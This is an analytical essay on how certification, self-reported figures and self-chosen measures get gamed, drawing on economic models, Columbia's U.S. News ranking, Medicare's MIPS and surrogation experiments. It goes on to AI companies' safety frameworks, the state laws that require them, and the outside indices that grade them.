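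In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, when sellers have varying costs of taking a test, a monopolist sets a higher pass mark than sellers would choose, charges a fee and tests fewer of them. In their example, participation falls from 47% to 30%. In Lizzeri's model, by contrast, sellers face no such costs and can always get a result. Buyers therefore can't attribute silence to a high cost or a missing result, and the monopolist can fully exploit sellers' fear of staying silent. His outcome is the limiting case of the table's bottom row, where r and the pass mark are both zero.

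Quality is also fixed in Lizzeri's model. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their product's quality. In this model, the certifier does improve buyers' information, and sellers make better products as a result, though not as good as they would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

Celik and Strausz's main result concerns whether a monopolist certifier supplies soft information, which the seller already has, or hard information, which only a test can produce. The certifier can reveal soft information without testing anything, by selling the same empty certificate at many prices. A seller with a chance of 0.8 pays 0.64, buyers see what she paid and infer the 0.8, and she earns 0.64. Any other payment would also bring in exactly what it cost, so she has no reason to misrepresent herself. (She has no positive reason to be honest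 either, but Celik and Strausz show that a tiny amount of real testing gives her one.) The certifier's average income rises from ¼ to ⅓.

Fully testing every product would create more value, ½ on average, because buyers would always purchase the right amount. But the certifier would have to let sellers keep much of that value. If it offers an informative test cheaply enough for weak sellers, strong sellers want it too, because they are more likely to do well on it. To stop strong sellers from posing as weak, the certifier must let them keep more of their earnings. It therefore restricts the tests it gives to weak sellers, and in the running example it does no testing at all.

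The general proof shows that the certifier can maximise its profit by revealing everything sellers already know, but that it leaves at least some of them without a full test. How much it tests depends on the market. If sellers earn θ³ instead of θ², so that buyers gain more from certainty, sellers with a chance above 0.75 of having a good product get a full test and the rest get a partial one. The sellers most likely to have a bad product are then tested least thoroughly.

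These results assume a single certifier that charges a flat fee. If it could charge only for favourable results, it could test everyone and collect all the value, but Celik and Strausz note that regulators often prohibit such fees because they invite manipulation. Celik and Strausz suggest minimum standards for the tests themselves to remedy the lack of hard information. Like DeMarzo and colleagues, they expect such standards to reduce participation, because weaker sellers may stop applying.

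### When certification is free

*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) shows that an audience can be worse off when certification is free if sellers must also pay to gather the evidence. In the model, more detailed evidence costs more, and the seller then pays a separate fee to have her finding certified. If the fee is zero, she gathers no evidence and has that fact certified.

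If certification is free, no equilibrium with real investigation can exist. Suppose the seller did investigate, and stayed silent after one particular bad finding. Buyers would then price silence at the value of that finding. But she could do better by looking slightly more closely, at almost no extra cost, so that the bad finding splits into one a little better and one a little worse. She would certify the better one and hide the worse one, so silence would be worth less than buyers had assumed. The same is true for any price buyers might attach to silence.

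A positive fee removes the temptation, because a slightly better finding is no longer worth certifying. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cost of evidence is κ times the squared distance between what the seller learns and average quality. She gathers evidence only if κ is at most 1 and the fee is between κ/4 and 1/2 − κ/4. If κ is 0.4, the fee must be between 0.1 and 0.4. At a fee of 0.2, she learns only whether quality is above 1/3. At 0.25, she learns only whether it is above 1/2, the most informative single cutoff for buyers.

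So the audience wants a fee that is neither too low nor too high, and a real certifier would struggle to find it. The result also depends on the seller being completely free to choose what she learns. A hospital that must use a standard test cannot look slightly more closely, and a lower fee may simply lead it to run more tests. The evidence stays coarse even as the cost of investigating, κ, shrinks towards zero. The seller never distinguishes more than one good and one bad finding, because she gains nothing from further detail.

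Openness about the investigation also discourages it. If buyers can see how the seller gathers evidence, she gathers none, because they then know she has no bad news to hide and value her product at the average. If the investigation is secret, she cannot prove that she did not look, so she may as well look. DeMarzo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for costly tests. Both results depend on the seller initially knowing no more about her product than buyers do. That is a strong assumption for an organisation that works with its product every day. If she already suspected a problem, buyers would treat a public refusal to investigate as a bad sign.

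### Audiences that misread a pass

In all these models, buyers know what a certificate means. At r = 0.01, they know that 90% of sellers can show a pass, so they pay only 0.55 when they see one. Real audiences seldom work this out. Few visitors to the Florida hospitals' pages opened Leapfrog's explanation of its method, even though the grade could affect their own surgery.

Suppose buyers treat any pass as if the mark were 0.5, and so pay 0.75. The seller then does best with the easiest test she can find. If r is 0.1 and buyers pay 0.24 when she is silent, a test that everyone passes gives her an average price of 0.70 instead of 0.5. The easy test raises her price by misleading buyers, whereas in the model of DeMarzo and colleagues sellers choose it even though it misleads nobody. A minimum standard helps in both cases, probably more when buyers are credulous.

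Buyers can also fail to notice silence. If they value a silent seller at 0.5, only results above 0.5 are worth showing, so the seller chooses a pass mark of 0.5 instead of the 0.24 she would choose for suspicious buyers. A careful reader would learn more from a certificate with the higher pass mark, but the seller would pay only 0.11 for the test instead of 0.26, so fewer sellers would take one.

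The models also assume that results are genuine. Milgrom's salesman can withhold information but cannot lie, and a seller in DeMarzo and colleagues' model cannot fake a pass. This assumption suits laboratory measurements better than written policies, which any organisation can produce whatever its conduct. Audiences must also have some idea of how many sellers have an innocent reason for silence. For a new kind of quality, they may not know whether any usable test exists, so the lack of one is a believable excuse and the penalty for silence is small.

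Finally, DeMarzo and colleagues assume the seller takes one test, and leave open what happens when she can take several and show only one. Suppose the test is noisy and a bad product passes a fifth of the time. If its seller secretly tries five times, she has about a 67% chance of at least one pass, and the certificate looks the same as one earned at the first attempt.

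## Written policies, self-reported figures and self-chosen measures, and how they become targets

In disclosure models, sellers prove their quality with tests. An organisation that faces a penalty for a blank can often fill it more easily, by writing a policy, reporting a figure about itself, or picking a measure on which it does well from a list the scorer offers. Outsiders can learn something from these responses, but much less if nobody can check them, and people treat them differently once money or reputation depends on them.

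### Written policies

A policy takes a few days of staff time to write and perhaps a meeting to approve. It can state what the organisation intends, and a carefully written one also states who is responsible and by what date. It does not show whether anyone acts on it, a question sociologists have studied since the 1970s.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their formal rules because outsiders expect any proper organisation to have them. Such rules often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them to satisfy outsiders but let staff do the job as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

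*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that this covers only one kind of gap. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose a hospital requires nurses to sign a log each time they wash their hands. If they ignore the log, or fill it in at the end of the shift, that is policy–practice decoupling. If they wash and sign every time but infections spread through badly cleaned equipment, that is means–ends decoupling.

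An inspector could probably find out that staff ignore the log by watching the ward for a day. Finding out that a well-kept log does no good takes infection figures and a reasonable estimate of what they would have been without the policy. That is hard in any field where results take years to appear or have many causes. Means–ends decoupling isn't quite compliance theatre, since the staff do behave differently, but a scorer who only checks whether the organisation follows its policy will miss it.

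Bromley and Powell expect this second gap to become more common, because demands for accountability push organisations to act on their policies whether or not the policies work. Stricter enforcement can even widen the gap. Inspectors need concrete, uniform rules to check a sustainability standard, so a farmer who knows a better method for her own land may have to abandon it to keep her certificate. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to study what companies' social responsibility programmes do for society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

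Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, compared policy with practice at 17 multinational companies, using 359 interviews with people inside and outside the companies. Companies under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When outsiders knew much less than the company did, managers faked compliance if they thought it was in their interests. When outsiders wanted conflicting things, managers muddled through, and a gap between policy and practice could open without anyone planning it.

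Seventeen companies are too few to show how common either pattern is, and managers may describe their own motives favourably. Still, the finding makes it harder to infer bad faith from a gap between policy and practice. It also makes manufactured measures harder to identify, because the idea depends on motive, and a policy that began as a sincere plan can end up looking exactly like one that managers wrote for show. Readers of AI companies' safety frameworks, which are also written policies, face the same difficulty.

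### Self-reported figures

An organisation can often report a figure about itself with little extra work, because it already keeps the records. Outsiders can also learn more from a figure than from a policy, since someone with another source may be able to prove the figure wrong. But this safeguard is weak if nobody checks the figure or if the organisation chooses what to count.

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American colleges for nearly forty years. A fifth of a college's ranking comes from a survey of leaders at other colleges, and the rest from figures the college collects itself. It reports some of these figures to the federal government, publishes some and sends some directly to U.S. News. Columbia University rose from 18th place in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition.

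In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the university's figures against records it had made public elsewhere. For class sizes, he compiled a spreadsheet of courses and their enrolments from Columbia's online directory. The ranking counts only classes with at least one undergraduate, and he could not tell which of 939 graduate-level classes qualified. So he calculated the figure twice, once assuming that none of these classes had undergraduates and once assuming that all of them did, reasoning that the true figure lay somewhere in between.

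| Figure | Weight in ranking | Columbia's report | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8%, with other class sizes | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | Included above | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most about 96% |
| Faculty who work full time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | About 8 to 11 |

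The full-time figure comes from Columbia's report to the government, which listed 1,662 part-time teachers outside the medical school. Columbia had told U.S. News there were 173. The 69 people without the highest degree in their field, one of whom had a Nobel Prize, were mostly language lecturers and arts faculty.

Every discrepancy that Thaddeus found favoured Columbia, though that doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Some of the differences came from decisions about what to count. Columbia told the government that it spent $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements put instruction and educational administration at about $2.1 billion and listed another $1.2 billion for patient care, which did not appear in the government report. Total spending was exactly the same in both documents. Their accounting rules differ, but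 New York University, which also runs hospitals, kept patient care out of its instruction figure. The choice mattered because spending per student made up a tenth of the ranking.

Graduation rates, which carried 22.6% of the ranking's weight, had a different problem. Thaddeus found no evidence that Columbia had misreported them, but the ranking left out transfer students, who made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates in 2020. Among students who started in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfers graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfers. Including the transfers would lower the overall rate to 92% and move Columbia from 6th place to 26th on that measure. Even if an audit had confirmed every graduation figure, readers would still have had the wrong impression of how Columbia's students fare.

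Most leading universities publish a Common Data Set, a standard form that shows how they arrived at figures like these. Columbia was one of only eight in the top hundred that did not, though it prepared two for internal use. Thaddeus points out that universities lost ground to Columbia by admitting on the form that some of their faculty lacked the highest degree. U.S. News in effect gave a figure full credit whether or not the university showed how it was calculated. If U.S. News had applied an evidence discount to unsupported figures, Columbia would have had a reason to publish the form.

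Columbia at first defended its rank, as Byrne (2022) reported in *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank*. By June the university had announced, in *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding US News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey*, that it would send no data that year because it could not finish reviewing its figures by the deadline. In September Boyce admitted that Columbia had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees, according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*.

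U.S. News ranked Columbia anyway and put it 18th, where it had started in 1988. The government does not collect class sizes, so U.S. News must have found that figure elsewhere, assumed a value or left it out. The fall of sixteen places therefore reflects both the loss of some flattering figures and whatever U.S. News did about the missing ones, and nobody can tell from it how much the errors had raised Columbia's rank. Thaddeus thought the new rank made no more sense than the old one. Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky high value* (2022) quotes him advising "paying no attention to these bogus rankings at all".

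### Self-chosen measures

Some scorers let the people they judge choose the measures. A decent argument for this is that a heart surgeon and a dermatologist do different work, so no single list would suit both. But a doctor who wants the best result mostly just has to calculate several measures and compare them, and outsiders then learn how well she does on the ones she picked.

Letting doctors choose which measures to report can raise their scores substantially without any change in patient care. Suppose a doctor must report six measures, and her score on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the others. If she can calculate only six measures, she averages 50. If better software or an assistant lets her calculate ten and report the best six, she averages about 68. With twenty to choose from, she averages about 83.

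Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, has used self-chosen measures on a large scale since 2017. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) scores doctors from 0 to 100 on quality, improvement activities, use of electronic records and cost, and raises or lowers their payments two years later. Doctors choose which quality measures to report, but MIPS gives any required measure they don't report the lowest possible score, zero.

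Amelia Bond and colleagues compared the 2019 scores of 80,246 primary care doctors with what happened to their 3.4 million patients. Doctors with low scores (30 or less) did worse than doctors with high scores (above 75) on three of five basic processes. For example, 58% of the low scorers' eligible patients had mammograms, compared with 70% of the high scorers'. The low scorers did slightly better on the other two processes, flu vaccination and tobacco screening.

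The scores were even less closely related to patients' health. After adjustment for differences between patients, the low scorers' patients had about 13% more hospital admissions but slightly fewer emergency visits, and four other outcomes did not differ significantly. On a combined measure of outcomes, 19% of the low scorers were among the best fifth of doctors, and 21% of the high scorers were among the worst fifth. Both figures would have been about 20% if the scores had been unrelated to outcomes. Given the gap in admissions, the score may have some value, but a patient could not safely use it to choose a doctor.

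RevCycleIntelligence, a trade news site, lists the choice of measures as one possible reason for the mismatch. Low scorers were more likely to work in small, independent practices. Low scorers with good outcomes treated sicker and poorer patients than low scorers with poor outcomes did. Bond suggests in Medical Economics' *Is MIPS missing the mark?* that the scores may reflect doctors' ability to keep up with paperwork more than their clinical performance. That fits the example of the doctor with more draws, though the study cannot separate the effect of choosing measures from that of failing to report them.

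Results for surgery are similar, with one exception. Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, matched 38,830 clinicians from the programme's first year with the results of the hospitals where they worked. Quality scores were unrelated to hospitals' overall rates of complications after surgery. But where cardiac surgeons had low scores, more patients died or returned to hospital after coronary bypass operations. This may be because heart surgery has better measures than other specialties, in which case letting clinicians choose their measures would do less harm there. A hospital's results also depend on many people besides the doctor with the score, so this comparison may miss real differences between doctors.

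MIPS continued after these findings, and in 2025 *Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, a study of five years of results, still described it as the largest Medicare programme of its kind for care outside hospitals. Since 2018 Medicare has tried to make the scores fairer by adding up to ten points for doctors whose patients have complex medical and social needs, but this bonus was already available to the doctors in Bond's study.

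### From filler to target

People first produce a filler, such as a written policy or a self-reported figure, to answer someone else's question. It usually becomes a target when the scorer sets a threshold. Medicare sets one each year and pays doctors more if they score above it and less if they score below it. A doctor just below the threshold then has a good reason to look for an easier measure, even if she never valued the score. By 2019, 86% of the doctors in Bond's study scored above 75, so the task for most of them had become staying above that score.

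Comparison with peers adds pressure even without a threshold. Under the guidelines for the student–faculty ratio, universities should count graduate students who share teachers with undergraduates. Thaddeus found that all of the top ten universities in the U.S. News ranking appeared to leave them out. At Johns Hopkins the ratio improved from 10:1 to 7:1 in a single year, which suggests that the university changed its definition. The University of Pennsylvania once noted that its ratio covered only undergraduates, but later dropped the note and kept the method. Once enough rivals do this, a university that follows the guidelines appears to have fewer teachers per student than they do, and its administrators have to explain why.

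Organisations then hire people to manage the figures they report. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent more than 100,000 hours in one year on reporting quality metrics. Small medical practices cannot spare the staff. For *Physician Practice Leaders’ Perceptions of Medicare’s Merit-Based Incentive Payment System (MIPS)*, Khullar, Bond and colleagues (2021) interviewed leaders of 30 practices, who found the administrative burden substantial and were ambivalent about whether the programme improved care. Hiring a specialist makes reporting easier, but the specialist's job is to improve the score, and she may know very little about why the measure was chosen.

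In the last stage, managers forget that a measure represents a goal and act as though it were the goal itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. For example, managers might try to raise customer survey scores when the company wanted satisfied customers. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less so when it depended on several.

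*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) reports a related experiment with 80 people recruited online. Each played the manager of a city water plant that wanted to cut costs by changing its chemicals. A consultant had offered nine options that differed in how much money they saved and how many microorganisms they left in the water. All nine kept microorganisms within the acceptable range, but participants read that poorer water could harm very young, very old or sick residents. Half received a fixed payment equivalent to $5, and the other half received a bonus of 20% of the savings.

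The average choice on the nine-point scale, where higher numbers meant more surrogation, was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. This is a large difference, about one standard deviation. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and cared only about savings within the permitted range, and told the rest that it was flexible and listened to warnings. These descriptions made no significant difference, but with only 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

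This is doubtful evidence of surrogation. The bonus paid people directly for choosing cheaper water, so a participant who understood the risk but wanted the money would have made the same choice as one who had forgotten the risk. The distinction matters in practice because a manager who knowingly pursues the bonus needs different incentives, while one who has forgotten what the measure was for might only need a reminder.

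An experimental study called *Surrogation* found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as if it were the real goal, even when their pay did not depend on it. Because the managers had no financial reason to pursue the measure, this is better evidence that they forgot the goal. The study also supports the idea that people surrogate because keeping the real goal in mind takes more mental effort. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an essay on the same subject, compares the effect with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple number replaces a person's richer values as well as changing their behaviour.

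Tayler also co-wrote an article, published in shortened form in the NZ Herald, that applies the idea to Wells Fargo. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a sign of success. Employees pursued cross-selling so hard that they ruined many of those relationships. According to the article, pay, sales quotas and a permissive culture also played a part, so the scandal illustrates surrogation but does not prove it.

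One remedy in the article is to use several measures, as the experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest. After the scandal, Wells Fargo adopted at least a dozen. A composite metric also combines several measures, but into one total, and a manager whose bonus depends on that total may treat it as the goal. Another remedy is to involve managers in choosing the strategy. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, a later experiment by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, found that people who had helped to select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Doctors in MIPS, however, choose how they are scored rather than the goal itself. They can pick measures that make them look good, and they have no particular reason to think about what Medicare wanted.

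People may more easily forget why a manufactured measure was adopted and what it misses. If a hospital spent months looking for a good sign of clean hands, some of its staff will remember why they chose it and what it leaves out. But if someone wrote the hygiene policy in an afternoon to avoid a score of zero, they had little reasoning to pass on, and the next manager finds only a requirement to keep the policy up to date.

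### When a policy binds its author

An organisation that publishes something for appearance's sake can still be held to it. Bromley and Powell describe growing pressure on organisations to make their practices match their policies, and critics can apply that pressure more easily when they have a written promise to quote. This happened to Leapfrog in Florida, where the judge held its own assurance about the survey against it.

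Other published records can have the same effect. Columbia presumably put its course directory online so that students could find their classes, and Thaddeus used it to show that the university's class-size figure could not be right. The provost conceded the point within seven months. Columbia kept its Common Data Sets private, so without the directory Thaddeus would have had only a suspicion.

Pressure can also come from inside a company. Where Crilly and colleagues saw managers muddling through, the outcome depended partly on how far the managers agreed about what outsiders wanted. A new manager who takes a neglected policy seriously, or the person hired to look after the paperwork, could be enough to change the outcome. This is an inference from their findings, and such pressure probably has less effect where senior managers are faking compliance.

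A specific policy binds an organisation more tightly than a vague one. Nobody can show that a hospital has broken a promise to take hand hygiene seriously. But if it promises to observe 200 handwashing opportunities on each ward every month and publish the results, anyone can see whether the results appeared. Organisations that expect critics to hold them to their promises therefore have a reason to keep them vague, and a scorer who gives both kinds full marks will mostly receive vague ones.

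## AI companies' safety frameworks and the ratings that grade them

Until 2023, AI companies did not publish rules for handling severe risks from their models. Californian law now requires the largest developers to have such a document, and outside groups grade what they publish. Safety frameworks therefore show what organisations write when saying nothing counts against them.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

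Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to add certain safeguards or pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish and follow safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published one and six that signed but did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

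At this stage a company without a framework risked only some embarrassment, which it could avoid by publishing a very thin document. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies and has accused several companies of breaking them.

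The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made the promise a legal duty from January 2026. It covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten matters, such as the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, their use of outside assessors and their response to serious incidents. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

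SB 53 also requires some evidence as well as a policy. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part in them.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same list and takes effect in January 2027. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each matter, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This wording may make it easier for New York's officials to reject a vague document.

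Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but its framework and audit requirements take effect only in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state law to require an annual independent audit.

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it meets these obligations by signing a Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The public may not see all of this document.

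### What a missing framework costs

| Law | Framework duty begins | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

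The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The European fine is for breaching the Act, not for lacking a framework as such, because a provider can decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way.

California legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York legislators cut both of the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation could previously have cost a company $10 million, and each later one $30 million.

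For the smallest company that SB 53 covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. It is less certain how many violations a missing framework would amount to. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation when a company departs from its own framework.

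California limits the fine to $1 million both for publishing no framework and for failing to comply with a published one. This gives companies a reason to publish a vague framework. Suppose a company makes ten promises specific enough for a court to test, and each has a 5% chance of leading to a proven breach and the maximum fine. The expected cost is $500,000. If the company instead describes its approach in general terms, it avoids the fine for publishing nothing and has almost no risk of being fined for a breach.

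Sums like these are too small to determine what a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars writes. But a proven breach also brings bad publicity and perhaps further lawsuits, and these too mainly affect companies that made specific promises.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the new framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

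A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that companies would publish fewer ambitions if each one could lead to a fine. But Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner than the voluntary one, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached, which leaves the company legally bound only by vague commitments and not by its detailed ones.

Stelling and colleagues offer some independent support for her description. They had access to both documents and graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. The highest score in their study therefore went to a document that Anthropic does not use to comply with the law.

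But the separation may not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policy arguably fits that definition. The law also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break this rule by claiming to follow its voluntary policy when it knew it did not.

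Moving every promise into the compliance document would not have made them permanent either. SB 53 requires a company to justify a change but does not require it to keep its commitments as strong as before. Anthropic published lengthy reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from the voluntary policy in February 2026, although it was not required to.

### Scoring what companies promise

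Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving 0% if its framework did not mention the matter. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

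| Dimension | Median company | Best company | Best provision from any company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring provision on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, using only promises that other companies had already made. The difficulty of writing good rules for a new technology therefore can't fully explain the low scores. But even this combined framework would miss nearly half the marks, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational.

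They suggest that the last column is highest for governance because companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from older industries, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. Effort may matter too. A company can describe a committee in a paragraph, but it needs some way of measuring risk before it can state how much it will accept and how it will know when it has exceeded that limit.

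Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and the median score for having a management risk committee was also zero. Companies that wrote frameworks mainly to please graders would presumably start with paragraphs like these, which are easy to write, but most have not written them. Perhaps they gave little thought to this kind of grader, or they were reluctant to announce a post because they would then have to fill it and listen to whoever held it.

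Companies outside the leading group had the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, a South Korean company, shared the top score for board oversight. Stelling and colleagues suggest that leading developers may have something to learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 may simply have received good advice, but its advisers also knew what SaferAI thought a framework should contain.

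A grader who only reads the text can still see which companies leave themselves room to do nothing, and can compare versions. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in the next. Both companies lost marks, which suggests that whatever prompted the changes mattered more to them than a better grade.

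The text of a safety framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore underrate a company with good practices but a thin document, and overrate one that writes a good document and follows it poorly. They give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

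The scores also do not show whether a promised process is any good. A company could earn marks for defining a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacked the expertise to find problems. So a score of 34% against 18% means one company promised more, or promised it more firmly. The difference would be evidence about safety only if companies with higher-scoring frameworks also behaved better, which the study did not test.

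The available comparison is not encouraging, though it covers only two companies. Meta and Google DeepMind scored almost the same on their safety frameworks, at 21% and 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### An index in which experts fill the blanks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a 35-question survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The overall score is the average across domains, on an American grade-point scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

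| Company | Overall score | Answered the survey | Has a published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so companies that don't answer directly lose a small number of points. If every domain counts equally and a reviewer weights the ten indicators equally, the survey indicator makes up a sixtieth of the total, or about 0.07 points on this scale. That could still have decided the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart.

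The indirect effect of not answering the survey is probably larger, because answers can fill gaps elsewhere in the assessment. For instance, Meta and Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy, but supplied details of their internal arrangements through the survey or related public documents. Selection may also explain the pattern, since a company with better practices has more to gain by describing them. This year was the first in which xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also criticised it for serious harms caused by its products.

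The index has no fixed rule for scoring missing information. Panel members choose their own weights, so each decides how to treat it, and they do not always agree. In the governance domain, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three received an F in that domain, so the harsher reading seems to have prevailed, but readers cannot see individual grades and so cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

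The panel appears to have applied something like an evidence discount to the frameworks themselves. xAI, which has a framework, got a D in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, got a D−, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams. One reviewer regarded xAI's thresholds as effectively non-binding, so a one-step difference between having a weak framework and having none looks about right. A checklist based only on whether a framework existed would have given xAI full marks and the other two none.

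The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several limits of its index. Companies control most of the evidence, so the institute finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The index leaves out spending on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. Because the index focuses on what the institute can document, it may also undervalue important qualities that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

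A few indicators also have a doubtful connection to a company's own safety. One is whether the company endorsed a statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could sign or disagree with the statement regardless of how careful it is.

Comparisons over time are easier to interpret, because 35 of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the winter 2025 index, only Meta improved and four declined. The two new indicators, which cover major incidents and military use, may explain some of the decline. Still, there is little sign in the results that grading has pushed companies to improve.

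The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of a model after release. Any item a developer doesn't disclose scores zero. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also introduced new indicators and added companies.

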